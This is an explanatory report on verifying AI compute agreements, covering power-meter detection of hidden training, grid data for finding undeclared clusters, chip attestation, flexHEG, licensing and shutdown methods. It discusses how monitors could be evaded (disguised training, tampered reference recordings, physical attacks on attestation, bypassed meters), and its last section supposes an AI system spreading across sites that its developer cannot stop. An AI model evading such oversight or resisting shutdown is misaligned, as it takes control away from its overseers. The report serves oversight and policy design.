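Verifiers cannot yet achieve the lower figures, because re-running work under the same conditions requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and no deployable method can confirm that from outside. Without it, the limit stays at about 100%. Even if only 5.9% of the capacity of 100,000 H100s were hidden, it could reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about 20 days. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to enforce a compute threshold.

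### Comparing power use with the declaration

Software that looks for training may miss training that is disguised in a new way. A verifier could instead record what the declared work looks like and investigate anything different. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a current probe to collect 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU. The declared work was inference and idle time, and the software was given no examples of training.

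The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including disguised training. Kimpson also ran it continuously on recordings with 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference. It detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle most of that time. Inference made up less than half an hour and caused no false alarms. With so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour per chip, which would be unworkable at a site with thousands of monitored chips.

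The method also depends on the reference recordings. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the problem is obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Tampering with the reference is more dangerous, because the software can then miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the software with known training, though these tests catch only some tampering.

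An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on almost constantly. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly at a nuclear site, which leads the IAEA to investigate but does not prove a violation.

### From single chips to real sites

None of these four detection experiments measured a working data centre. Three used individual chips or small groups of chips, and the fourth was a simulation. Kimpson's test used a model with 168 million parameters, while a commercial site might run hundreds of far larger models for different customers. Nobody knows how quickly the list of reference recordings would grow, or how often normal changes in customers' work would set off alarms.

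The opponents were also fairly weak, because the researchers wrote the disguises themselves, whereas a government could assign a large team to the task for years. Scher and Thiergart, writing before these experiments, expected that identifying work from power use would be difficult against such an opponent. The new results are better than that suggests, particularly for training on many chips, but they do not establish whether the method would work against a government.

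A useful next test would be to put a meter on a real cluster of at least several hundred chips and pay an independent team to try to evade it. Meanwhile, inspections could replace some of the missing technology. Baker and colleagues also propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which could start sooner because they need no new equipment.

### What monitoring reveals about lawful users

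A data centre's tenants may include hospitals, banks and power companies unconnected to frontier AI. How much a verifier learns about them depends on what it measures. Network taps could expose patient records or payment data if the traffic is unencrypted. Power readings reveal much less, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to work out a model's design and to reconstruct users' text.

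Taking measurements less often and from farther away reduces this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's software lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in every 256, so a verifier would not need recordings as detailed as their originals. A meter for the whole site is even more private because it combines every tenant's power use.

Even basic readings show when a chip is busy. If a grid operator rents chips to simulate faults in its network, an observer could infer from a sudden burst of work at night that the grid is in trouble. A verifier should therefore protect these readings and delete them once it has finished its checks.

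Lawful work can also resemble training. A hospital that analyses the day's scans in regular batches overnight might show a similar pattern of power use. Under Kimpson's method, a hospital that switched to a new scan-reading model would trigger alarms until the verifier had recorded the model. In an emergency, the hospital might not have time to wait for that, so an alarm should lead to a phone call before anyone interrupts the work.

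Shavit's scheme would create paperwork for small users. An inspector cannot tell from one snapshot whether it came from a large or small run, so the operator must keep a transcript of both. The water company that trains its chlorine model in two and a half minutes on a single H100 would have to keep these records, even though the chance of a snapshot in that time is about 1 in 6,000.

The simplest solution may be to put essential services on a separate group of chips exempt from the checks. A thousand exempt H100s would supply only as much compute as the unconfirmed 5% at the 20,000-chip site. The risk is therefore small if the verifier limits how many exempt chips one company can use across all its data centres.

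## Finding undeclared data centres from electricity data

Checks on declared work cannot detect an undeclared data centre. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, explains this limit with two terms from arms control. Correctness means that the declared chips do what their owner says, and completeness means that no chips are missing from the declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrate on monitoring known chips. As the compute needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

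Sales records leave many AI chips untraced. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s working together would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show which building it is in, and most AI compute is outside the very large sites that Epoch AI has counted.

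*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggested that purchases of other data-centre equipment could also help identify undeclared sites. Undeclared chips can also be hidden at a declared site. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors compare data centres with their designs to rule out hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections.

### What satellites can find

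Analysts can use satellites to look for large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it has rows of cooling towers or large chillers, yet the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. That much cooling is unusual for a small building, since only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

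The cooling equipment for a cluster of 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better. Infrared images could help because chips give off so much heat, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says smaller violations might require more precise energy monitoring.

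These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone were, a verifier could not fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

### Where the 16-chip limit comes from

Developers may be able to spread one training run over many small sites, so researchers are looking for ways to find clusters that satellites would miss.

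The smallest cluster that Parshall considers comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Countries would have to put every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

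Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit partly to fit the treaty's training limits. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the level at which training is banned. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000, so very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the 16-chip limit to be "challenging".

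### How a small cluster looks on a meter

Parshall asks whether electricity meter data could be used to find a cluster of only 16 H100 chips. Each chip uses up to 700 watts, and the server's processors, memory and fans bring the total to about 1 kilowatt per chip, or 16 kilowatts for the cluster. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%. Parshall assumes 60%, for a total of about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 average American households use. That would stand out on a home's meter, so the search can focus on commercial and industrial customers.

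Two figures help to narrow these down. Average load is the energy a customer uses divided by the number of hours. Load factor compares the average with the peak:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

An office that averages 50 kilowatts and peaks at 100 has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of a business that closes at night. A cluster that trains around the clock has a load factor close to 1.

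Using a US government survey, Parshall estimates that about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six (0.8%) had a nearly constant load, with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to check. But this figure is extrapolated from only six buildings, and the sample was mostly university and public buildings.

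Parshall concludes that a utility could almost always find a cluster that had its own meter. About 85% of US commercial meters are already smart meters, which record electricity use every hour or every 15 minutes, often enough for most of the analysis.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful. A load of 100 kilowatts is ordinary for a mid-sized business, and telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also run steadily. A water pumping station might too, and Parshall's building figures don't include pumping stations. However, Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether electricity data can distinguish an AI site from other customers, while Parshall only uses the data to make a list for inspectors. Such a list can be useful even if many of the sites on it aren't AI sites, provided inspectors can visit them all.

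### Energy balancing and stolen power

If a cluster bypassed its meter, the customer's records would not show the electricity it used. Utilities look for such loads with an energy balance. The power entering a line must equal what the customers on it use plus what is lost in the wires and transformers. If 2,000 kilowatts enter a line, the customers' meters add up to 1,900 and the expected losses are 70, 30 kilowatts are unexplained.

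BC Hydro, British Columbia's electricity utility, used energy balancing to find power theft by cannabis growers. It estimated that it was losing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year to theft, an average of 97 megawatts. Parshall estimates from police records that there were several thousand sites, each drawing 20 to 32 kilowatts for lighting, similar to a 16-chip cluster. According to BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program*, the utility installed 1.93 million smart meters and compared customers' use with readings from about 9,000 points on the grid. Crews then searched for illegal connections in areas where the comparison showed unpaid use. The Invermere Valley Echo reported that theft fell by 80%.

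Energy balancing explains only part of the decline in theft. Theft had been declining since 2012, and Parshall notes that BC Hydro began adding the grid readings only in October 2014. A BC Hydro executive also credited more "voluntary compliance". An energy balance also cannot reveal a cluster whose owner pays for all its electricity, because the customer's meter accounts for the load.

The search for unauthorised cryptocurrency miners by the utility in Chelan County, Washington, is a closer precedent for finding data centres that pay for their electricity, because most of the miners paid their bills. One of the utility's methods was to watch for sustained jumps in electricity use. By March 2018, the utility had found 28 operations.

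Parshall also tried an energy balance on data from the California Institute of Technology's campus. Switching on a 26-kilowatt cluster would cause a jump five to seven times the size of the usual fluctuation, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times the size of a jump that already occurred about once a day. The campus meters took readings every second, whereas an average BC Hydro line serves about 1,300 customers whose meters report far less often. Parshall has not tried the method on a line like that. The test particularly needs an independent check because it appears in the paper's appendices, which Parshall says AI wrote.

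False alarms would be a serious problem nationally. The United States has about 200,000 of these local lines, and one false alarm a day on each would mean about 6 million a month.

### How many inspections it would take

A small cluster is much harder to detect if it shares a meter with a far larger user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough electricity to mask a 16-chip cluster, and calculates how many random visits inspectors would need to make.

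A developer would need about 130 such clusters to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, and inspectors would have to find only one of them. At about 2,650 visits a year, they would see 2.3% of the 235,000 sites in that time. The chance of missing all 130 clusters would be about 0.977¹³⁰, or 5%.

Inspectors would not know the size of the clusters in advance. The table gives Parshall's estimates of how many visits a year they would need if they had to search for several sizes at once.

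| Size of training run | 90% chance of detection | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33,100 | 40,000 | 52,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5,350 | 6,750 | 9,780 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 620 | 800 | 1,220 |

For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration makes about 30,000 workplace inspections a year.

The estimates assume that inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit the right site, and that electricity data reveal every cluster that makes up a large part of a customer's load. The simplest screen Parshall tested missed 17% to 26% of such clusters. If that screen were used and inspectors recognised a cluster only half the time, a search for a run spread over many sites would take about four times as many visits as estimated.

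The draft treaty's own ban would be much harder to enforce. On Parshall's assumptions, two 16-chip clusters could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. By the same method, inspectors would need to make about 91,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the clusters. Random inspections might therefore be practical for a threshold like California's, but probably not for the treaty's.

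These are one author's estimates for one country, and they leave out off-grid power. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to power a large hidden site itself. Parshall also assumes that the verifier can trust the meters. That is reasonable when a government checks domestic companies, but a rival state could falsify its utilities' records.

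Spreading a run over 130 sites would involve many more people, including technicians, electricians and the sites' own staff. Any of them might report it, so protecting whistleblowers could help uncover runs that are missed when relying on meter readings.

### Privacy and the law

Sacramento's public electricity utility spent more than a decade searching customers' smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing. It sent police more than 33,000 tips, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). Parshall cites the programme as evidence that utilities can find loads much smaller than a 16-chip cluster. But a California court ruled that the programme broke a state law against disclosing residents' electricity data, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represents the petitioners.

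According to court filings cited by Parshall, the programme also broadened as the utility lowered its threshold for suspicion from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. EFF argues that the searches disproportionately harmed Asian residents.

A search for AI clusters could be much narrower. A 16-chip cluster uses about 19,000 kilowatt-hours a month, nearly seven times Sacramento's last threshold, so a law could set a high threshold and exclude homes. Parshall notes that US constitutional protection against searches is weaker for businesses than for homes, and that officials can use administrative warrants. Energy balancing is harder to restrict to businesses because it needs readings from every customer on a line, but a utility could do the calculation itself and report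 only the unexplained load.

Utilities would also need a legal basis for naming customers. BC Hydro reported confirmed theft to police but told The Tyee (2018) that it did not volunteer information about suspected growers who paid their bills, in keeping with privacy law. Owning 16 AI chips is legal, so without a new law a utility would have no offence to report.

Surveillance may also change what people do. BC Hydro said that electricity theft rose dramatically after a law allowed local governments to obtain lists of homes that used a lot of power. Some growers may have started stealing power to stay off the lists.

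### The risk of pooling grid data

An international agreement might require countries to share electricity data. Scher and colleagues think this would be relatively easy because the data is "generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources". That is plausible for the very large users they discuss, such as aluminium smelters, whose power lines are visible from space.

Parshall's method needs much more detailed data. A national database of lines and customers could show which line supplies a hospital, when a water company's pumps are busiest and where the grid has little spare capacity. That information would be useful to anyone planning an attack, so a system for finding hidden compute could make the grid less secure.

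Leaving the data with the utilities that already hold it would be safer. Each utility could run an agreed test and give inspectors only a list of sites to visit. To check that the utility had done this honestly, inspectors could visit its offices and repeat the test on a random sample of lines. They would still have to protect the list, because it might include hospitals and telephone exchanges, which also use electricity around the clock.

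## Chips that prove what they run

Many AI chips can produce a signed statement of their identity and the software they have loaded, a process called attestation. This adds to the evidence that meters and inspectors collect from outside the chip. Manufacturers developed attestation for cloud customers, who rent machines they never see. Researchers hope regulators can use it to check developers' claims about their training runs.

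### How attestation works

Attestation has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker sets a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognise the key's signatures.
2. Each time the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that the maker has signed. It also calculates a hash of the software it loads.
3. The verifier sends a random number, as in a location ping. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the hashes.
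4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100 already has a built-in key, a checked start-up and signed reports. Comparing models by their hashes keeps the comparison short, because the file for a 100-billion-parameter model takes up about 200 gigabytes while its hash has fewer than a hundred characters.

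The chip's report covers the software loaded at start-up, which usually doesn't include the model. To prove which model is running, the approved software must contain a small program that hashes the model file before loading it. A verifier who has read that program's code and recognises the program's hash in the report can rely on the hash the program gives for the model.

The approved values change over time. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that when a trusted component needs a security update, Intel issues a new signed version, which everyone involved must install before verifiers can check for it. A machine with last month's firmware might therefore fail the check even though nobody has tampered with it.

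### Keeping data from the machine's owner

Companies routinely encrypt stored data and network traffic, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Whoever runs the machine can then read that data. For an AI service, it includes users' questions, the model's answers and the model weights.

Confidential computing is meant to keep data private even from the owner of the machine that processes it. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the owner never receives. The hardware also detects attempts to alter the contents. A hospital could withhold the key to its patient records until an attestation showed that the approved software was running in a protected area. The cloud provider could then process the records without being able to read them.

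AI systems need this protection on both CPUs and GPUs, because the CPU, a general-purpose processor, runs the main program and sends work to the GPUs. Intel and AMD make CPUs with protected areas, and Nvidia introduced the feature for GPUs in the H100's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that GPU attestation depends on a protected CPU. The H100 encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU, but not its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

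Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, treats 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one protected unit, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Nvidia says the system is already in full production. A training run on 30,000 GPUs would still need more than 400 of these units, and the verifier would have to combine their reports.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without confidential computing on a machine with eight B200 chips. With well-configured software, confidential computing slowed inference by about 1% to 3% and training by 10% to 13%. With poorly configured software, it slowed inference by 30% to 40%.

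With protection on, the GPUs calculate as fast as before, but communication takes longer. Each task the CPU sent to a GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulated chatbot that sent about 181 tasks for each step, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the tasks cut the slowdown to 4%. Training slows down more because the chips must encrypt the corrections they exchange. If the training slowdown were the same across thousands of chips, which Asad and Grunseid did not test, a 98-day training run would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but Nvidia similarly claims up to 98% of normal performance.

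Confidential computing can also make oversight harder. Nvidia's chips turn off some detailed timing and profiling tools in confidential mode, because the readings could leak protected data. A cloud provider acting as a verifier could still use its billing records and measure power use, but it would learn less about the workload. A regulator might have to ask the customer for an attestation instead.

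### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip started with particular software. If that software also hashed the model, the attestation shows which model file the chip loaded. This protects well against substitution, because the hash would no longer match if a supplier replaced an approved model with a cheaper one or an intruder altered the weights before loading.

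Attestation does not show that the model is safe or that its advice is right. If a grid operator approved a model that underestimated demand on very hot days, every attestation would confirm that the flawed model was in place. A model can also give bad advice if a broken sensor sends it false readings. Nvidia says that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". An attacker who takes over a program after it has started may also leave the recorded hashes unchanged.

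SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports another weakness, found by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A widely used way of combining attestation with encrypted connections does not guarantee that data reaches the server the customer checked, so a hospital could verify one server and send its records to another. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none solved the problem. The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. An internet standards group is working on the protocol.

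Regulators would want proof of more complicated claims. A developer might need to show that it ran a safety test and got a certain result, or that a training run stayed below a compute threshold. Ansari thinks trusted execution environments could eventually support such claims without revealing the model or its training data. But a hash only identifies the program that counted the compute. Somebody still has to check that the program counts correctly and that no other chips contributed to the run.

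The verifier must also trust the manufacturer, because every report depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, found that most of the system's components were closed and that Nvidia had left many technical details undefined. A hospital may accept Nvidia's assurances, but China's government, which has already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, probably would not.

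### When the owner cannot be trusted

According to SecurityWeek, researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated some of these protections on Intel and AMD processors, and their attacks also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs.

This is most damaging when the verifier distrusts the machine's owner. A government that used attestation to monitor chips in a rival state would be relying on hardware that the rival controls. A developer that stored its model weights in a hostile country would have the same problem.

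Attestation is still useful when the machine's owner wants the proof. A water company might use it to check whether someone has altered its software over the internet. A remote intruder cannot physically attack the machine, and the company has no reason to.

Cloud computing is an intermediate case. Confidential computing still protects a customer from other tenants and from most of the provider's staff, who work remotely. But the customer also depends on the provider's locks, guards and background checks, even though the technology is often sold as removing any need to trust the provider.

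Ansari argues that chips used for governance don't need perfect protection. Cheating should cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance, and an attack by a state should leave traces that inspectors can find. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would physically modify thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, because it could affect a whole production run.

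The argument about numbers is stronger for monitoring than for secrecy. A state trying to hide a frontier training run might have to defeat the protection on thousands of chips, while a thief trying to steal a model's weights may need to defeat it on only one machine.

### What the manufacturers have done

Intel and AMD responded that their products were never designed to withstand this kind of attack. AMD (2025) said it planned no fix. Intel (2025) said an optional setting on its newer processors gives extra protection against some of the attacks. It also advised customers to find out how well a machine is physically guarded, and noted that owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. A hospital could require these certificates from its cloud provider, along with an audit of the building.

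In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an additional precaution. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that in November 2026 the company announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems. The chips are for embedded equipment and would not protect the GPUs in a large data centre, but they suggest that some customers will pay for physical protection.

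Intel is also retiring SGX, the older of its two confidential computing systems, after its next generation of server processors. It will focus on TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine and so suits AI work better. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that support for existing SGX machines will continue into the early 2030s. Infrastructure operators often keep equipment for decades, so any that rely on SGX will need to plan a replacement.

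### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a system that rival states could trust even when one of them owns the chips. It would add a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor" to an AI chip.

The enclosure would contain the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open it, a circuit would erase the secret keys, and the chip could no longer sign valid claims. The circuit could also be set to destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

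The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could examine all data and instructions going in and out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which the processor would check a claim and issue a signed certificate that the owner could share or keep private. The processor would need a reliable clock for any claim that involves time.

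Suppose a developer wants to prove that a training run on 30,000 chips used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip. A run at the threshold would average about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations per chip. The processors would exchange signed totals and produce a single statement that the run was below the threshold. The verifier would not learn the exact total or anything about the model's design.

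Petrie and colleagues suggest several other uses. Two states could test a model without the developer revealing its weights or the tester revealing the questions. A developer could also encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. A foreign hospital could then use the model privately without being able to copy it.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large training run that had not undergone a required safety test. The chip's owner, a government or a group of states could set the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might block a chip that had not installed a firmware update for, say, three months. That would be risky for an isolated control system, which cannot download updates.

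The proposed design would be open source, unlike Nvidia's present system, so that every party could inspect it. Each side would also need to check the factories and take sample chips apart to confirm that they matched the published design. Even then, a state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by producing chips without the guarantee processor.

FlexHEG has limits that better engineering would not remove. A chip cannot detect how people will use its results. If a model searches a power company's software for flaws, the calculation may look the same whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them. Small projects could also use chips without the system, so it would mainly govern frontier AI.

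*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that hardware checks of this kind could be an alternative to restricting models whose weights anyone can download. But some of those models already run on consumer hardware, and Gomes acknowledges that older machines are difficult to deal with.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but expect high physical security to take several years. Early versions might use the confidential computing features of existing chips, with a modified network card acting as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, tamper-evident seals, sensors and cameras could provide basic physical protection. Seals and cameras would also be the quickest option for chips already in use, because they don't require a chip redesign.

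### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's April 2026 review assesses 20 mechanisms for governing compute. Seven of them monitor chips, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. The table explains the four ratings and gives examples. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a basic version is much easier to build than a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A product or working prototype exists | Cloud billing records; rough power monitoring; physical inspections; export controls |
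| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers; location pings; chip registers; attestation based on existing commercial chips |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype exists | FLOP counters on chips; attestation that withstands a state with physical access; flexHEG; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; networking limits built into chips |

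A national regulator can make good use of the first two groups, since it can inspect local companies and punish those that lie. Rival states cannot rely on each other's records or courts, so an arms-control treaty would depend much more on the third group, whose mechanisms are among the least developed.

FLOP counting seems almost ready because the H100 already has counters that record its operations, but it is still years away. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them too weak to use against a determined cheat. Ansari suggests adapting the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and developing enclosed processors like flexHEG for international agreements.

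These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Ansari states that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work spread over several chips, but Asad and Grunseid have tested it on eight chips. That removes one obstacle to attesting large training runs, though a frontier run uses thousands of chips.

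### Why the timing matters

Ansari uses an earlier estimate that chip-level mechanisms would need 18 months to 4 years of research and development, then about 4 years to become widespread. If the work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The delay matters because governments can require new features only from manufacturers they can influence. Today the United States could impose a feature on most of the world's new AI chips through a rule that applied to Nvidia and TSMC. If Huawei or another company outside the agreement came to supply a large share, buyers who disliked the feature could buy from that company instead. The United States would then have to persuade China to adopt the feature.

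Ansari estimates that this opportunity could close as early as 2032 or as late as 2036. The fastest schedule would barely meet the earlier date, and the slowest would finish about a year before the later one. Both dates are rough and depend on how quickly China improves its chipmaking, which experts dispute, and on whether developers learn to train frontier models across many scattered sites.

Rapid growth in chip sales could shorten the second stage. If the world's total computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the feature, chips without it would provide 40% of that capacity after one year, 16% after two and less than 3% after four.

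The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will not gain a guarantee processor, so chips without one could still provide a lot of compute even if they were a small percentage of the total. A successful programme would still need registers, seals and inspections for the older chips until they wore out.

Ansari advises governments to fund the research now but not to pass laws that assume the mechanisms already exist. Governments could start by buying small numbers of tamper-resistant servers for their own sensitive work and hiring independent teams to attack them. This would test the physical protection before anyone relied on it in a treaty, and the servers would be useful even if no treaty followed.

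## Turning compute off

A verifier who discovers a forbidden training run still needs a way to stop it. Cloud providers can close a customer's account, but many large developers own their chips. Remote disabling, which means stopping or limiting a chip or data centre from outside, could work on those chips too. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Who holds the control | What triggers it | How fast it acts | Does it exist? |
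|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable chip licence | Whoever issues the licences, such as a regulator or a group of states | A licence runs out and nobody renews it | Days or weeks, depending on the licence | Only as designs |
| Limit on chip connections | The manufacturer, following a rule set before sale | Nothing, because the limit is always on | At once, but it only prevents large clusters | Not in chips |
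| Ordered shutdown | The data centre's operator, acting on a government order | The order | As fast as staff can act | Physically possible, but few laws provide for it |
| Disconnection from the grid | The grid operator and the local utility | A power emergency | Within 30 minutes at some Texas sites | In Texas law since 2025 |

### Chips that need a new licence

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares a chip licence to a temporary password. The issuer supplies a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of work, such as a set number of operations. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs slowly until its operator obtains another key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give control of these licences to a central authority, which could pause large training runs around the world by refusing to renew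 them.

Researchers call the method offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a constant connection. Staff could carry new licences in by hand, so the method could work in an isolated control room that location pings cannot reach.

The size of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. At 40% utilisation, an H100 takes about 29 days to use up a licence for 10²¹ FLOP, so a chip whose licence was renewed yesterday would run for another four weeks. A licence a tenth as large would run out in three days. But an owner of 30,000 chips would then need about 10,000 renewals a day instead of 1,000, and an outage at the licensing office over a long weekend could stop all the chips.

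Ansari describes a version from RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. A 98-day training run would then take about 27 years. A hospital model that normally reads a scan in two seconds would take more than three minutes, which might be tolerable for a routine scan but not in an emergency department.

The quickest way to introduce licences would be through firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support them within a year if they accept only signed firmware, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power, all fairly common features. As with attestation, physical attacks would be hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

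*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design for future chips. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential part of the chip and require their own up-to-date authorisation, so an attacker who disabled one would gain little. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would add at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks, but even blocks three times that size would add only 1.5%. The main delay would be the time manufacturers need to design the new chips and buyers need to replace the old ones.

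### Limits on how chips connect

A manufacturer could instead make chips that work together only in small groups. One proposal that Ansari reviews would allow fast links within an approved group but limit links to chips outside it to less than 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, sending the 200 gigabytes of corrections for a 100-billion-parameter model would take more than three minutes, whereas ordinary training exchanges them about once a second.

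This limit is the least dangerous to essential services because nobody can use it to switch anything off. A hospital with 16 chips would probably never be affected by it. For the same reason, it cannot stop someone from misusing a finished model on a small group of chips.

New training methods also weaken it. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case exchanging corrections only every 38 minutes. If this method worked as well for a 100-billion-parameter model, the three-minute delay would lengthen training by only about 9%.

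### Ordering a data centre to shut down

The simplest method, described by Scher and Thiergart, is to unplug a data centre from both its main and backup power, which requires no special chips. An outsider could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, knowledge of its generators and perhaps thermal images. If the site also does important work unrelated to AI, staff could unplug only the AI chips, and cameras or inspectors could confirm it. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to keep the two kinds of computing in separate buildings.

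California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of it. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which quotes the bill, a developer would also have had to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill left that judgement to the developer, who may not know which hospitals or power companies use its model through another firm's product.

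### Stopping an AI system that runs in many places

Some proposals concern an emergency in which an AI system acts dangerously and its developer cannot or will not stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching off works in many settings, but only if people notice the danger in time, know which machines are involved, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. Even then, other people and systems may already have acted on the AI's output.

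*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says authorities would first have to find the hardware running the system. In the best case, the system would have spread to only a few data centres that are easy to locate. If it had reached large numbers of personal computers, shutting it down would be much harder, and tracking it might be "effectively impossible". The paper therefore also recommends measures to stop such a system from spreading and acquiring resources.

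Running a system at many sites makes it easier for inspectors to detect, since they need to find only one site, but harder to shut down, since every copy must be stopped. Suppose the system is running at 40 sites, and the authorities have an independent 95% chance of stopping it at each one in time. The chance that they stop it everywhere is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

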